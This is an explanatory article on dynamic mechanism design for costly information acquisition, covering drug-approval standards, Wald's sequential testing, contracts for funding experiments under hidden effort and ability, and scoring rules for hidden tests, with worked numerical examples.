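# Dynamic mechanism design for costly information acquisition by an agent

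## One party gathers evidence and another decides

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first test it and send the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency's staff review the evidence and decide whether to approve the drug. FDA's *Development & Approval Process* explains that they do not test drugs themselves, apart from some limited research on quality and standards. So the company pays for the trials and profits from approval, while the FDA, which has to consider patients, makes the decision. Dynamic mechanism design for costly information acquisition is the branch of economic theory that studies what rules the deciding party should announce in advance in such arrangements, when evidence arrives piece by piece and the other party has to pay for each piece.

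In economics, the principal is the party that decides and the agent is the party that gathers the evidence. A sample is one costly observation, such as a patient's response or a whole trial, that carries information about whether the project is good or bad. The principal commits beforehand to a mechanism, which is a set of rules specifying what evidence wins approval and any payments between the two parties. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2014) lists several other examples. A firm looks for evidence of synergies to persuade an antitrust authority to let it take over a competitor. A manager collects information so that headquarters will back his project, and an author runs robustness checks to satisfy a journal editor.

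The approval standard is the strength of evidence at which the principal approves. It screens out bad projects, but it also affects how much the agent must spend on evidence to win approval. The FDA long expected two well-designed trials for a new drug. In February 2026 Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, announced that one such trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the norm, though BioPharma Dive reported that the agency may still ask for two. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to the novel drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that one was already the most common number of studies per approval from 2017. Among drugs that companies would test anyway, a lower standard lets more useless ones through. But it also leads companies to test drugs that they would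 have dropped rather than pay for a second trial, and some of those drugs work.

### Who pays, who sees, who stops, who decides

A clean version of the drug case comes from McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*. The company bears the larger share of the cost of testing. Both sides see the results as they come in, which is realistic if the regulator can make companies register their trials beforehand. The company may quit at any moment and the regulator cannot prevent it. Only the regulator can approve, and no money passes between the two. (McClellan's own subject is approval standards that change as the evidence comes in, but the set-up serves for the general problem.)

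Other arrangements differ on these points, and each difference creates its own problem. A foundation may pay a laboratory for experiments that it cannot watch, so the laboratory can keep the money and do little work. This is moral hazard, which arises when the principal cannot observe the agent's effort or sampling. A company may have learned something about its drug in early research, before the regulator was involved. This is adverse selection, which arises when the agent knows something relevant before the two sides sign a contract.

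When monetary transfers are possible, the principal can also pay the agent or charge him. Charging him is often not possible, because he has no wealth or the law protects him. Models of such cases impose limited liability, which means that the agent never has to pay the principal.

The conflict arises because the firm and the regulator benefit differently from approval. A company can earn revenue from a useless drug, at least for a time, and does not bear all of the harm. Henry and Ottaviani's main case is therefore a firm that values a bad drug's approval more than the regulator does. Such a firm wants to stop testing and launch sooner than the regulator would when results are good, and it is slower to abandon the project when results are bad.

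### Wald's problem: one person samples and decides

The mathematics began with a problem involving only one party. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* retells the story from Friedman's memoirs. During the Second World War, the US Navy compared two projectile designs by firing them in pairs. The standard statistical plan was to fix the number of firings in advance, say 1,000, and declare design A superior if it won more than 53 per cent of them. A Navy captain, Garret Schuyler, objected that this could be wasteful, because a seasoned ordnance officer would often see after a few hundred rounds that the rest were unnecessary. Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, then analysts at the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, could not solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

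Wald replaced the fixed number of observations with a choice after each one: the tester accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, or takes another observation. A stopping rule specifies whether to take another observation after every possible history. Wald published the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). In a more practical account that followed the same year, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, the investigator first chooses the risks of the two possible errors, then accumulates cases until the total evidence is strong enough. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential analysis*, sequential testing considerably reduces the average number of observations.

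The lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* illustrate the saving from stopping early with an example in which each observation either settles the question or gives no information, with probability one half each. A plan that stops once the question is settled, or after five observations at most, takes 1.94 observations on average and leads to the same decisions as a plan that always takes five.

Wald's tester starts from tolerable error rates. A decision-maker who has to pay for samples would rather start from the costs of sampling and of wrong actions, as Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949) do in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*. At each stage, the decision-maker either stops and acts or continues sampling. They characterised the best plan in general and gave explicit solutions for two actions and a constant cost per sample. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015),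 in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, credit Wald with solving the hypothesis-testing problem and the 1949 paper with solving its Bayesian counterpart, in which the decision-maker holds a probability and revises it.

The belief, written p, is the current probability that the project is good. The odds are p divided by 1 − p. The following example is simple enough to try other rules on later.

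A project is good or bad with equal odds, 1:1. Each sample is right with probability 2/3: a favourable result turns up with probability 2/3 if the project is good and 1/3 if it is bad. A favourable result therefore doubles the odds, and an unfavourable one halves them. Opposite results cancel, so only the net count matters. Three more favourable results than unfavourable ones put the odds at 8:1, in whatever order they came. Approval is worth +1 to the principal if the project is good and −3 if it is bad, and rejection is worth 0. At belief p, then, approval is worth

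p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3,

which is positive only when p exceeds 3/4, or odds of 3:1. Approving at the outset would lose 1 on average, so a principal who had to decide at once would reject.

Let her run the tests herself, for the moment, at a cost of c per sample. Write V(p) for the most that she can expect from belief p onward. Then

V(p) = max { 0, 4p − 3, −c + E[V(p′)] },

where p′ is the belief after one more sample and E[ ] takes the average over the two possible results. The three terms are rejecting, approving and sampling again. Each V depends on the V after it, and one solves such equations by working backwards from a distant last date and then letting that date recede.

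The best plan is to sample while the belief lies between two thresholds, reject below the lower one and approve above the upper one. The expected payoff of any fixed plan of sampling and deciding is an average of what it earns on a good project and what it earns on a bad one, with weights p and 1 − p, so its graph against p is a straight line. V is the upper edge of all these lines, so it curves upward. Approving at once gives one of these lines, and V never falls below it. Because V curves upward, if it touches that line at two points, it must touch it everywhere in between. Approving at once is best when p = 1, so if it is also best at some lower belief, it is best at every belief from there up. The same argument applies to rejection, starting from p = 0, which leaves a single interval in the middle where sampling is best.

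With c = 0.05, the principal in the example should sample while the odds are strictly between 1:2 and 16:1. Sampling is worth only 0.028 to her, so it is barely worth starting. If each sample costs 0.02, she should continue between 1:8 and 32:1, and sampling is worth 0.19. A lower sampling cost thus moves both thresholds outward. Both upper thresholds are far above 3:1, the odds at which approval breaks even, because a mistake loses three times what a success gains and another sample costs little by comparison.

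A deadline changes the thresholds for stopping but not the form of the optimal rule. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), an overview of the statistics that firms use to compare two versions of a product, reports that in a class of these problems with a deadline, the beliefs at which it is optimal to continue form an interval at each stage, though the interval may differ between stages. In its worked example, which has ten observation windows, the upper threshold is roughly constant through the sixth window and then declines because there is less and less to gain from waiting.

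### Money already spent

The formula for V(p) has no term for past spending. Suppose the decision-maker has already spent S on samples. If she stops, she gets the better of 0 and 4p − 3, less S. If she takes another sample, she gets −c + E[V(p′)], less S. Both options subtract S, so her choice is the same whether S is 0.05 or 5. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) treats the value of collecting more data in the same way. Its value functions exclude "costs already incurred", and continuing is right exactly when the expected regret from stopping now exceeds the cost of the next round plus the expected loss after it.

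The past still matters through the belief, which sometimes takes more than one number to describe. Fudenberg and colleagues study a person who chooses between two items without knowing how much better one is than the other. If the evidence is evenly balanced after a long look, the items are probably about equally good, and she has little to gain from looking further. She learns very little from the same balance after a short look. The range of evidence over which she keeps looking therefore shrinks towards zero as time passes. The time she has spent looking matters only as information, and the cost of looking so far is still irrelevant.

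In *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022), a lone decision-maker does best with fixed cutoffs, but two players who race to act first and cannot see each other stop at random times in equilibrium, if they gather information at all.

The sunk-cost result applies to one person whose future payoffs do not depend on what she has already spent. A principal can make the agent's future payoffs depend on her total spending, as a 2026 scheme for refunding part of the cost of trials does.

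### The same project with an agent

The agent now gathers the evidence, and the principal decides whether to approve the project. The agent pays c for each sample, and both see every result. Approval is worth 1 to him whether the project is good or bad, so he buys evidence only because the principal demands it. In this example, she commits to approve when the odds that the project is good reach 8:1, and he gives up if they fall to 1:2, which is called his quitting point.

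How often does the project win approval? The average of tomorrow's possible beliefs always equals today's belief, because nobody can expect to be persuaded in a known direction. The process starts at belief 1/2 and ends either at 8/9 (odds of 8:1) or at 1/3 (odds of 1:2). If q is the probability of approval, then

1/2 = q × 8/9 + (1 − q) × 1/3,

which gives q = 0.30. Of the approved projects, 8/9 are good. It follows that a good project wins approval with probability 8/15 and a bad one with probability 1/15.

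The expected number of samples follows from the net count of favourable results, which starts at 0 and ends at +3 or −1. If the project is good, the count ends on average at 3 × 8/15 − 1 × 7/15 = 17/15. Each sample raises it by 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average, so the agent takes an average of 17/15 ÷ 1/3 = 3.4 samples. If the project is bad, the count ends on average at −11/15 and falls by 1/3 per sample, so the average is 2.2 samples. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall mean is 2.8. The agent's value is therefore 0.30 − 2.8c, or 0.16 when c = 0.05.

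But at that cost he will not quit at 1:2. The table shows the same calculation for lower quitting points, with the approval standard still at 8:1 and c = 0.05.

| Agent quits at | Approval if good | Approval if bad | Approval overall | Mean samples | Agent's value | Principal's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:2 | 0.533 | 0.067 | 0.300 | 2.80 | 0.160 | 0.167 |
| 1:4 | 0.774 | 0.097 | 0.435 | 5.08 | 0.181 | 0.242 |
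| 1:8 | 0.889 | 0.111 | 0.500 | 7.00 | 0.150 | 0.278 |

He does best by quitting at 1:4, which can also be checked at the point of decision. At odds of 1:2, continuing until either 8:1 or 1:4 gives him a 0.194 chance of approval and takes 3.26 more samples on average, at a cost of 0.163. He continues because this leaves him 0.031 ahead. At 1:4, a further attempt with 1:8 as the new quitting point has a 0.114 chance of approval and costs 0.17, so he stops.

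The point about money already spent also applies to him, since he faces a fixed standard and only chooses when to stop. He may have reached 1:2 after a single unfavourable result, with 0.05 spent, or after seven mixed results, with 0.35 spent. In the second case he loses on average whatever he does, but continuing still improves his position by 0.031.

The same example illustrates two conditions on mechanisms. A mechanism is incentive compatible if the agent does best by acting and reporting as intended. The mechanism that approves at 8:1 and intends the agent to stop at 1:2 is not incentive compatible when a sample costs c = 0.05, because he continues to 1:4. It is incentive compatible when c is between about 0.059 and 0.107. The participation constraint requires that the agent never does better by walking away. The mechanism violates this constraint when c is above 0.107, because the value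 0.30 − 2.8c is then negative and he never takes the first sample. Since he can walk away at any time, the constraint has to hold at the start and after every history.

The agent can sample until he reaches the standard and then present his case without misleading the principal about the project, as long as every result is visible. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, gives the general reason. The stopping rule multiplies the probability of the data by the same factor whether the project is good or bad, so it cancels out of the principal's belief. Accordingly, in each row of the table a good project is exactly eight times as likely to win approval as a bad one, and so one approved project in nine is bad wherever the agent quits.

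The chance that a given bad project gets through does rise, from 0.067 to 0.097, when he gives up at odds of 1:4 instead of 1:2, but it can't exceed 1/8 however long he persists. If the project is bad, a sample doubles the odds with probability 1/3 and halves them with probability 2/3, so on average it multiplies them by 2/3 + 1/3 = 1. Statisticians call a non-negative measure of evidence an e-value if its average is at most 1 when the project is bad. The odds are an e-value because they start at 1 and do not grow on average. The probability that such a quantity ever reaches 8, the level at which the project gets through, is at most 1/8.

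### How the agent departs from the principal's wishes

The agent may quit at 1:4, although the principal would like him to continue because she pays nothing for samples and an approval at 8:1 is worth 5/9 to her. A further attempt with 1:8 as the quitting point would bring her 0.063 on average and him 0.114. Their joint gain of 0.178 (summed before rounding) exceeds the cost of 0.170, so the attempt is worth making for the two of them together. He declines because he would pay the whole cost and receive only part of the gain. If samples cost more, he quits earlier, at 1:2, or does not begin.

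He may also sample too long. The same behaviour can count as too little sampling or too much, depending on who bears the cost. Economists judge a mechanism against the first best, the outcome if the principal could see and control everything. If she also has to pay the 0.05 per sample, that outcome is Wald's solution, and she would abandon the project at 1:2. An agent who carries on to 1:4 at her expense then wastes her money. If she paid for the samples and he bore no cost, he would never quit. A bad project would reach 8:1 one time in eight, and in the other seven cases the sampling would go on forever.

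The agent can shirk if the principal cannot observe his work. Suppose she pays him 0.05 per sample and relies on him to report the results. He can run no tests, report favourable and unfavourable results alternately, starting with a favourable one, and collect the fee each time. The reported odds then move between 2:1 and 1:1, so they never reach a level at which she would stop sampling. He does even better by inventing three favourable results, which secures approval.

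Hiding results is subtler, because everything the agent shows may be genuine. Suppose he runs real tests but discards the unfavourable ones. He then needs only three favourable results, which take 4.5 tests on average for a good project and 9 for a bad one. At c = 0.05 he always gains by continuing, so he wins approval with certainty and his value rises from 0.181 to 0.66. A principal who takes the three results at face value thinks the odds that the project is good are 8:1 when they are still 1:1, and loses 1 on average. Henry and Ottaviani point to the allegation that Merck withheld evidence for years on the adverse effects of its drug Vioxx. A 1997 US law created a public registry of clinical trials and a 2007 law expanded it, which makes it harder for a company to leave a trial out.

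Finally, the agent may misstate what he knew at the start. Suppose he ran one sample privately before he approached the principal, so the odds are now either 2:1 or 1:2, and only he knows which. If the principal also knew, and wanted odds of 8:1 before approving, she would ask for two net favourable results in the first case and four in the second. An agent with the bad private result therefore has reason to claim the good one. If she believes him, she approves after two net favourable results, when the true odds are only 2:1. That is below her break-even point of 3:1, and she loses 1/3 on average. Asking him is useful only if the rules make the honest answer at least as profitable as the false one, which usually means leaving some agents with more than they need to take part. An agent's information rent is what he earns above his cost because of what he alone knows.

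## Funding experiments that end with a success, 1998 to 2016

Most economic models of paid research assume simpler evidence than a stream of mixed results. Each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability λ if the project is good, but never succeeds if it is bad. The funder and the researcher can both see a success, which earns a prize and ends the work. An engineer trying to build a prototype is in roughly this position, because a working prototype proves that the idea was sound, but a failed one doesn't prove that it was unsound.

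### When to give up

A bad project always fails and a good one fails with probability 1 − λ, so each failure multiplies the odds that the project is good by 1 − λ. After n failures,

odds = starting odds × (1 − λ)ⁿ.

If the prize is 1, a lone decision-maker with belief p expects pλ from the next attempt, and she should make it as long as pλ is at least its cost c. Her belief falls with every failure, so if the next attempt is not worth its cost, no later one will be. She therefore does not have to work backwards from a distant date, as she would in Wald's problem.

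Suppose the odds start even, λ is 0.2 and c is 0.05. Each failure multiplies the odds by 0.8, and she continues while p is at least 0.25.

| Attempt | Belief before it | Chance of success | Expected gain after cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.089 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.390 | 0.078 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 0.339 | 0.068 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 0.291 | 0.058 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.247 | 0.049 | −0.001 |

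She therefore makes up to five attempts. She succeeds with probability 0.336 and makes 4.18 attempts on average, so the plan is worth 0.127 to her. If she gives up, she has spent 0.25, but as in Wald's problem, past spending is irrelevant to her choice.

A more able researcher should sometimes make fewer attempts. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, point out that higher ability (λ) makes each attempt more likely to succeed on a good project, but also makes each failure stronger evidence that the project is bad. At the same prior odds and cost, the right number of attempts is three if λ is 0.12, five if it is 0.2, four if it is 0.5 and two if it is 0.8.

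### When the agent can keep the money

*Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard and Learning* (Bergemann and Hege, working paper 1997, published 1998) adds this kind of learning to a contract between an investor and an entrepreneur. The entrepreneur controls the investor's money and may divert it. The best contract gives him a time-varying share of the prize, but the project may still stop inefficiently early.

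The example above shows why. Suppose the investor hands over 0.05 for each attempt, and the entrepreneur, who has no wealth of his own, can secretly pocket it. With only one round, he works if his expected reward is at least 0.05. His chance of success is 0.1, so he needs half the prize. The other half has an expected value of 0.05, so the investor just breaks even.

Now add a second round. After one honest failure the chance of success is 0.089, so he needs a share of 0.5625 to work in that round, which is then worth 0.05 to him. In the first round he compares two plans. If he pockets the money, he has 0.05 and still believes that the project is good with probability 1/2, so the second round is worth 0.1 × 0.5625 = 0.05625 to him. If he works for a share s, he expects 0.1s, plus a 0.9 chance of going on to a second round worth 0.05. Setting the two equal gives

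0.1s + 0.045 = 0.05 + 0.05625,

so s = 0.6125. That is 0.1125 more than he needed when there was only one round. Of this, 0.05 makes up for the second-round money that he loses by succeeding, and 0.0625 for the optimism that he keeps by not trying. The investor now expects only 0.039 from the first round, which cost her 0.05, and she loses on the second round as well. She will fund one attempt, although five are worth making.

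The share in this example falls from 0.6125 to 0.5625 because success ends the entrepreneur's access to the money. Bergemann and Hege (2005), in *The Financing of Innovation*, compared investors who can observe how the entrepreneur uses the funds with investors who cannot. Funding stopped too early in both cases. The release of funds slowed over time when the investor could observe their use and sped up when she could not.

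Promising that there will be no second round would not remedy this, because the entrepreneur knows that with a prize of 2, the investor would profit from funding another attempt after the first failure. *Incentives for experimenting agents* (Hörner and Samuelson, 2013) studies a principal who cannot commit to her future actions. The more the agent expects to earn after a failure, the more she has to pay him to work now. In the efficient equilibria, the agent works as much as possible for an initial period, and then both sides switch to the worst continuation equilibrium. The prospect of this switch reduces what the principal must pay for early effort, and it is credible because neither side can gain by deviating alone.

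### Hidden effort and hidden ability

Halac and colleagues gave the principal full power to commit and allowed payments in either direction. The agent bears the cost of each attempt and does not care about the prize, which goes to the principal. She cannot see whether he works, and only he knows his ability (his value of λ). She offers a menu of contracts, and he picks one.

Either friction would be harmless on its own. If effort is hidden but the principal knows that λ is 0.2, she can sell the agent the project for 0.127 up front and let him keep the full prize of 1 if he succeeds. He then faces the lone decision-maker's problem and makes up to five attempts, while the principal keeps the whole surplus. If instead she can see effort but not ability, she can pay exactly 0.05 for each attempt and offer two contracts, one for each ability, with the efficient number of attempts in each. The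 agent earns nothing above his cost under either contract, so he is willing to choose the one meant for his ability.

Both solutions fail when effort and ability are both hidden. The agent can collect payments for attempts without making them, and the price of the project has to depend on ability. Suppose an able agent has λ = 0.2 and a less able one has λ = 0.12. The project is worth 0.127 when the able agent runs it and only 0.018 when the less able one does, who should make three attempts. An able agent who bought it at the lower price would keep 0.109.

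The principal does best by making the less able agent's contract shorter and slightly less generous. The bonus is just large enough to make his last permitted attempt worthwhile, and an up-front fee takes away his expected earnings. The next table shows her options when one agent in ten is able and there is no discounting. The able agent's rent is what he could earn by taking the less able agent's contract, so his own contract has to give him that much.

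| Attempts allowed to the less able agent | His bonus | Surplus from his work | Able agent's rent | 0.9 × surplus − 0.1 × rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.0100 | 0.0333 | 0.0057 |
| 2 | 0.890 | 0.0158 | 0.0618 | 0.0080 |
| 3 | 0.955 | 0.0179 | 0.0863 | 0.0075 |

The principal allows the less able agent two attempts, because a third would add 0.0021 to the surplus from him but 0.0244 to the able agent's rent. The able agent still makes the efficient five attempts. His contract can have a fee of 0.065 and a bonus of 1, which leaves him the required 0.062. The less able agent has no reason to choose this contract, since at that bonus the project is worth only 0.018 to him, less than the fee.

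Halac and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally in their model. The able agent works for his efficient time, and the less able agent works for his efficient time or less. The principal can always deter the less able agent from taking the able agent's contract by raising its stakes, because he fails more often. She can't use the same method to keep the able agent from taking the less able agent's contract. By working at random 60 per cent of the time, the able agent can match the less able agent's success rate of 0.12 while working less, so he profits from any contract the less able agent would accept.

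A better pool of agents may therefore produce fewer successes. If the proportion of able agents rises from 10 to 20 per cent, the principal cuts the less able agent's attempts from two to one, because she now pays the rent twice as often. The average chance of success falls from 13.5 to 11.5 per cent. Without the hidden information, it would have risen from 17.7 to 19.5 per cent.

Penalties can provide the same incentives. The less able agent in the example pays a fee of 0.003 and gets 0.890 if he succeeds. The principal could instead pay him 0.887 at the start and demand 0.890 back if he has not succeeded after two attempts. The two contracts give the same net payment after every outcome, but they differ if he can leave halfway. Under the penalty contract he would keep the advance if he left, whereas under the bonus contract he has already paid the fee and can only gain by staying. Halac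 and colleagues compare penalties to a publisher's advance, which an author may have to return if the book is late. Bonuses resemble contract farming, in which a company sells seed to a farmer and agrees in advance to buy the crop.

When later money is worth less than money now, the less able agent's bonus has to rise over time. This result is for the case in which the able agent's efficient stopping time is the later of the two. Let δ be the value today of 1 received a period from now, p_t his belief before attempt t if he has worked throughout, and T his last attempt. The bonuses satisfy

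b_T = c / (p_T λ) and (b_t − δb_{t+1}) p_t λ = (1 − δ)c.

The second equation compares working now with delaying the attempt. Delay saves the agent (1 − δ)c, so success now must be worth enough more than success later to offset that saving. The required bonus grows as p_t falls. With δ = 0.9 and two attempts, the bonuses are 0.884 and 0.890. With no discounting, they are equal. The entrepreneur's share fell because he lost funds by succeeding, which doesn't happen here.

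The problem is harder when the able agent should stop no later than the less able one. The able agent loses confidence faster, so if he took the other agent's contract, he might shirk for part of it. In one three-period example, Halac and colleagues found that he might work in the first and third periods and rest in the second. They solved this harder case only without discounting.

The assumption about payments matters more for practice. If the agent never has to pay the principal, the principal cannot charge the up-front fees. Both types then earn a rent if she has both experiment, and both typically stop too early. Learning also matters, because if everybody knew that the project was good, the principal would not shorten the less able agent's work, though she might exclude him.

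There is little evidence for these contracts. Halac and colleagues cite a field experiment in Zambia in which farmers bought tree seedlings and received a reward if the trees survived for a year. Of the farmers who paid a positive price, 35 per cent had no trees a year later. The researchers varied the price and the reward but paid only at the end of the year, so the experiment did not test whether rewards should rise with time.

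### When to reward failure or early success

In all of these contracts, the agent earns his reward by succeeding. Khalil, Lawarrée and Rodivilov (2026), in *Rewarding success and failure*, found an exception by adding a second task. Their agent first experiments to learn whether a product is cheap to make, then produces it whatever the result. Success means discovering that the cost is low. The agent has private information about the chance of a low cost, so one type is more optimistic than the other.

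An agent who shirks saves effort during the experiments and is later overpaid, because the principal takes the lack of success as bad news and overestimates his production cost. A pessimistic agent could even profit by claiming to be optimistic and then shirking, so the principal may have to leave him a rent to keep him honest. She can pay this rent after failure, since an optimistic agent expects to fail less often and finds the payment less attractive. She must then also raise the rewards for success, or he would stop working. Paying after failure can be optimal when private information is the main problem and the experiments are very accurate. When hidden effort is the main problem, Khalil and colleagues find the usual result, that the principal should reward only success.

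The principal may also want the pessimistic agent to experiment for too long. Suppose the two types put the chance of a low cost at 0.7 and 0.5. If the cost is low, each attempt reveals it with probability 0.8. After two failures, their beliefs fall to 0.09 and 0.04. The types then disagree much less about the cost of production, so an optimistic agent has less to gain by posing as a pessimist.

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) studies a different hidden choice. The entrepreneur is willing to work, but the investor cannot see whether he tries new approaches or persists with old ones. The entrepreneur pays for each new approach himself and gets only part of the prize, so he tries too few. If both sides know how hard the problem is, his share of the prize should fall over time, because early incentives are the most valuable: a new approach opened early raises the chance of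 success in every later period. This front-loading differs from that in the diverted-funds models because here both sides want success as soon as possible.

Uncertainty about difficulty can instead raise the entrepreneur's share. As failures accumulate, he may come to think the problem is impossible, and the investor may offer him a larger share to keep him exploring. The share can therefore fall, rise and fall again. Wu's result covers only contracts under which the entrepreneur adjusts his search smoothly, so it excludes contracts with deadlines.

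In *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (Li 2026), the agent is a scientist who can also hide good news, a promising result that he may see before any success. If the principal could see it too, she would lower his bonus, because an agent who knows that the project is good needs less encouragement. When only he sees it, he would conceal it to keep the higher bonus. Li proves that a schedule of success bonuses that depends only on time is optimal for the principal. The bonuses rise during a research stage and then drop to a low constant level, at which only an agent with good news continues. His reports don't affect his pay, so he gains nothing by concealing or inventing a finding.

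### When no success settles the matter

An agent who seeks approval cares about the outcome even without a bonus. The harder problem is that approval does not prove the project is good. In the earlier example with mixed results, the principal approved at odds of 8:1, and the agent, who valued approval at 1, gave up at 1:4. If she adds a bonus of 1 for approval, he continues until the odds fall to 1:8, and the chance that a bad project is approved rises from 0.097 to 0.111. A bonus for success does not have this effect, because it is never paid for a bad project.

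Selling the project no longer fully solves the problem either, because a company that buys the right to launch a drug does not bear all the harm to patients, whereas the buyer of a prototype bears the consequences of its failure. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) examines a related case with a single noisy experiment whose result may favour a launch. Its contract combines a bonus for launching with a capped share of the project's value. Under limited liability, the principal cannot charge the agent for a harmful launch, so a share of the value alone does not stop wasteful experiments.

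New evidence can now also raise or lower the odds. In the success model, if the agent has worked as intended, the principal can work out the current odds from the number of failures, so a contract with a fixed last date is enough. With mixed results, the same number of samples may leave the odds at 4:1 or 1:4. A deadline would be the same in both cases, although the agent has good reason to continue in the first and to stop in the second. The principal needs rules that depend on the results, or payments that are delayed until the truth is known.

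## Rewarding hidden tests when the truth later comes out, 2012 to 2026

*A principal–agent model of sequential testing* (Gerardi and Maestri, 2012) gives the example of a drug company that hires scientists to find out whether a new drug has a side effect. The company cannot watch them work or tell a genuine finding from an invented one. But once enough patients have taken the drug, everybody learns whether the side effect exists. The company can hold back the scientists' pay until then and compare their report with the facts.

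### Paying for a correct report

A scoring rule bases the agent's reward on his report and what turns out to be true. In the earlier project with even odds and mixed results, a test costs 0.05 and is right with probability 2/3. Suppose the principal promises a prize w if the agent's report, "good" or "bad", proves correct. An agent who guesses expects w/2, while one who tests and reports the result expects 2w/3 − 0.05. He therefore tests if w/6 is at least 0.05, which means the prize must be at least 0.30. He has no reason to lie afterwards, because a false report would cut his chance of the prize from 2/3 to 1/3.

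The principal pays 0.20 on average for a test that costs 0.05. The agent keeps the other 0.15 as rent because he could have earned that much by guessing. The principal could avoid this rent if she could charge him for a wrong report. If she paid 0.15 for a correct report and charged 0.15 for a wrong one, he would earn nothing on average by guessing and would just cover his cost by testing. *Buying Opinions* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) proves a general version of this result. A principal who can base pay on the true state can get the agent to learn, and honestly report, anything he is able to learn. If she can also charge him, and he cares only about his average payment, she need not leave him any rent. The models that follow all assume limited liability, which rules out such charges.

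Equal prizes work in this example only because the odds are even. Suppose they are 2:1 in favour of a good project. An unfavourable result then brings them to 1:1, so no single result can make "bad" the better guess. The agent is right with probability 2/3 whether he tests or not, so equal prizes, however large, give him no reason to test. The principal has to pay twice as much for a correct "bad" as for a correct "good", so that the agent is indifferent between the two guesses before he tests. Prizes of 0.45 for "bad" and 0.225 for "good" are then enough to make him test.

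Li and Libgober (2023), in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, trace the study of scoring rules to Brier's 1950 work on weather forecasts. His quadratic rule, in one common form, gives a forecaster 1 minus the square of the gap between his stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). He does best by stating his exact belief, but the rule may not reward him enough to gather information. In the even-odds example, a test raises the agent's expected score only from 0.750 to 0.778. To make him test, the principal would have to multiply all the scores by 1.8, and would pay 1.40 on average instead of 0.20.

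### A series of hidden tests

In Gerardi and Maestri's model, the agent can run up to T tests, one per period. As in the funding models, a test succeeds with probability λ if the project is good and never if it is bad. But here only the agent sees a success, and he cannot prove it. In each period he secretly decides whether to test and then reports a success or a failure. A reported success ends the work. The principal then makes her decision, and the project's quality becomes known.

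The principal pays the agent in only two cases: when he reports a success and the project is good, and when he reports only failures and the project is bad. If he reports a success and the project is bad, he must have lied. He may have been unlucky if he reports only failures and the project is good, but paying him then would reward him for not looking. She makes no payments along the way, because she can postpone any such payment, with interest, at no cost to either side, and then make it depend on whether the project is good.

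With a single test, even odds, λ = 0.2 and c = 0.05, each of the two payments is 0.5. If the principal could see a success, she would need only the payment for success, which costs her 0.05 on average. Because she can't, she must also pay for a correctly reported bad project, which costs another 0.25 on average. She needs this second payment because an agent who claims a success without testing is right half the time and so expects to earn 0.25.

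The agent can cheat in many ways over several tests, but Gerardi and Maestri show that the principal has to deter only three of them. The agent could claim a success at the start without testing, skip one test and report a failure, or hide a success and announce it later. If these three are unprofitable, so is skipping several tests, because an agent who has skipped one is more optimistic than the principal thinks and is therefore keener to run the next.

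In the cheapest contract, the payments for correctly announcing a good project satisfy the same two equations as the less able agent's bonuses in Halac and colleagues' model. The new element is the payment for a correctly reported bad project,

w_B = c / (λ(1 − p_1)δᵀ⁻¹) + c(1 + 1/δ + … + 1/δᵀ⁻²),

where p_1 is the agent's belief before the first test, δ is again today's value of 1 received a period later, and the second term is zero if there is only one test. With five tests and δ = 0.9, w_B is 0.998, and the payments for a good project are as follows.

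| Test | Belief before it | Payment for correctly announcing a good project | Value of that payment at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.801 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 0.390 | 0.827 | 0.670 |
| 4 | 0.339 | 0.848 | 0.618 |
| 5 | 0.291 | 0.860 | 0.564 |

As in Halac and colleagues' model, the payment rises as failures make the agent more pessimistic. But its value discounted to the start falls over time, so the agent never gains by holding back a success. Without discounting, the payment stays at 0.860 throughout.

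The agent's rent equals what he would expect to earn by claiming a success immediately. Without discounting, this rent is 0.25 for one test and 0.43 for five. If a discovery is worth 1 to the principal, as in the funding example, five tests produce a total surplus of only 0.127, which is less than the rent, so she will not hire him at all. If a discovery is worth 4, she stops after six tests, although 13 would be efficient. Gerardi and Maestri prove that the best contract never lasts longer than the efficient number of tests.

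More accurate tests do not always lower the agent's rent. With two tests and no discounting, his rent is 0.28 when the accuracy λ is 0.2, 0.15 when it is 0.5 and 0.31 when it is 0.9. Rent is high with poor tests because working gives him little advantage over guessing. With very accurate tests, one failure makes him so pessimistic that the principal has to offer a large payment for the second test, which tempts him to skip the first.

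The agent may also start with private information. Gerardi and Maestri allow two types, an optimist and a pessimist, and require the same number of tests from both. The pessimist needs larger payments for announcing a good project. An optimist could take the pessimist's contract and claim a success immediately, so the principal has to give him at least what this would earn. If the types start with beliefs of 0.5 and 0.4 and there are two tests without discounting, the optimist's rent is 0.36, compared with 0.28 if the principal knew his belief.

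The pessimist also gains, because the principal pays him more for correctly reporting a bad project, whereas the less able agent in Halac and colleagues' main model does not gain. If the two types' beliefs are close, both get the same contract. The principal offers separate contracts only if the pessimist starts out less confident than the optimist would be after one failure. The optimist's contract then pays more for announcing a good project early and less for correctly reporting a bad one.

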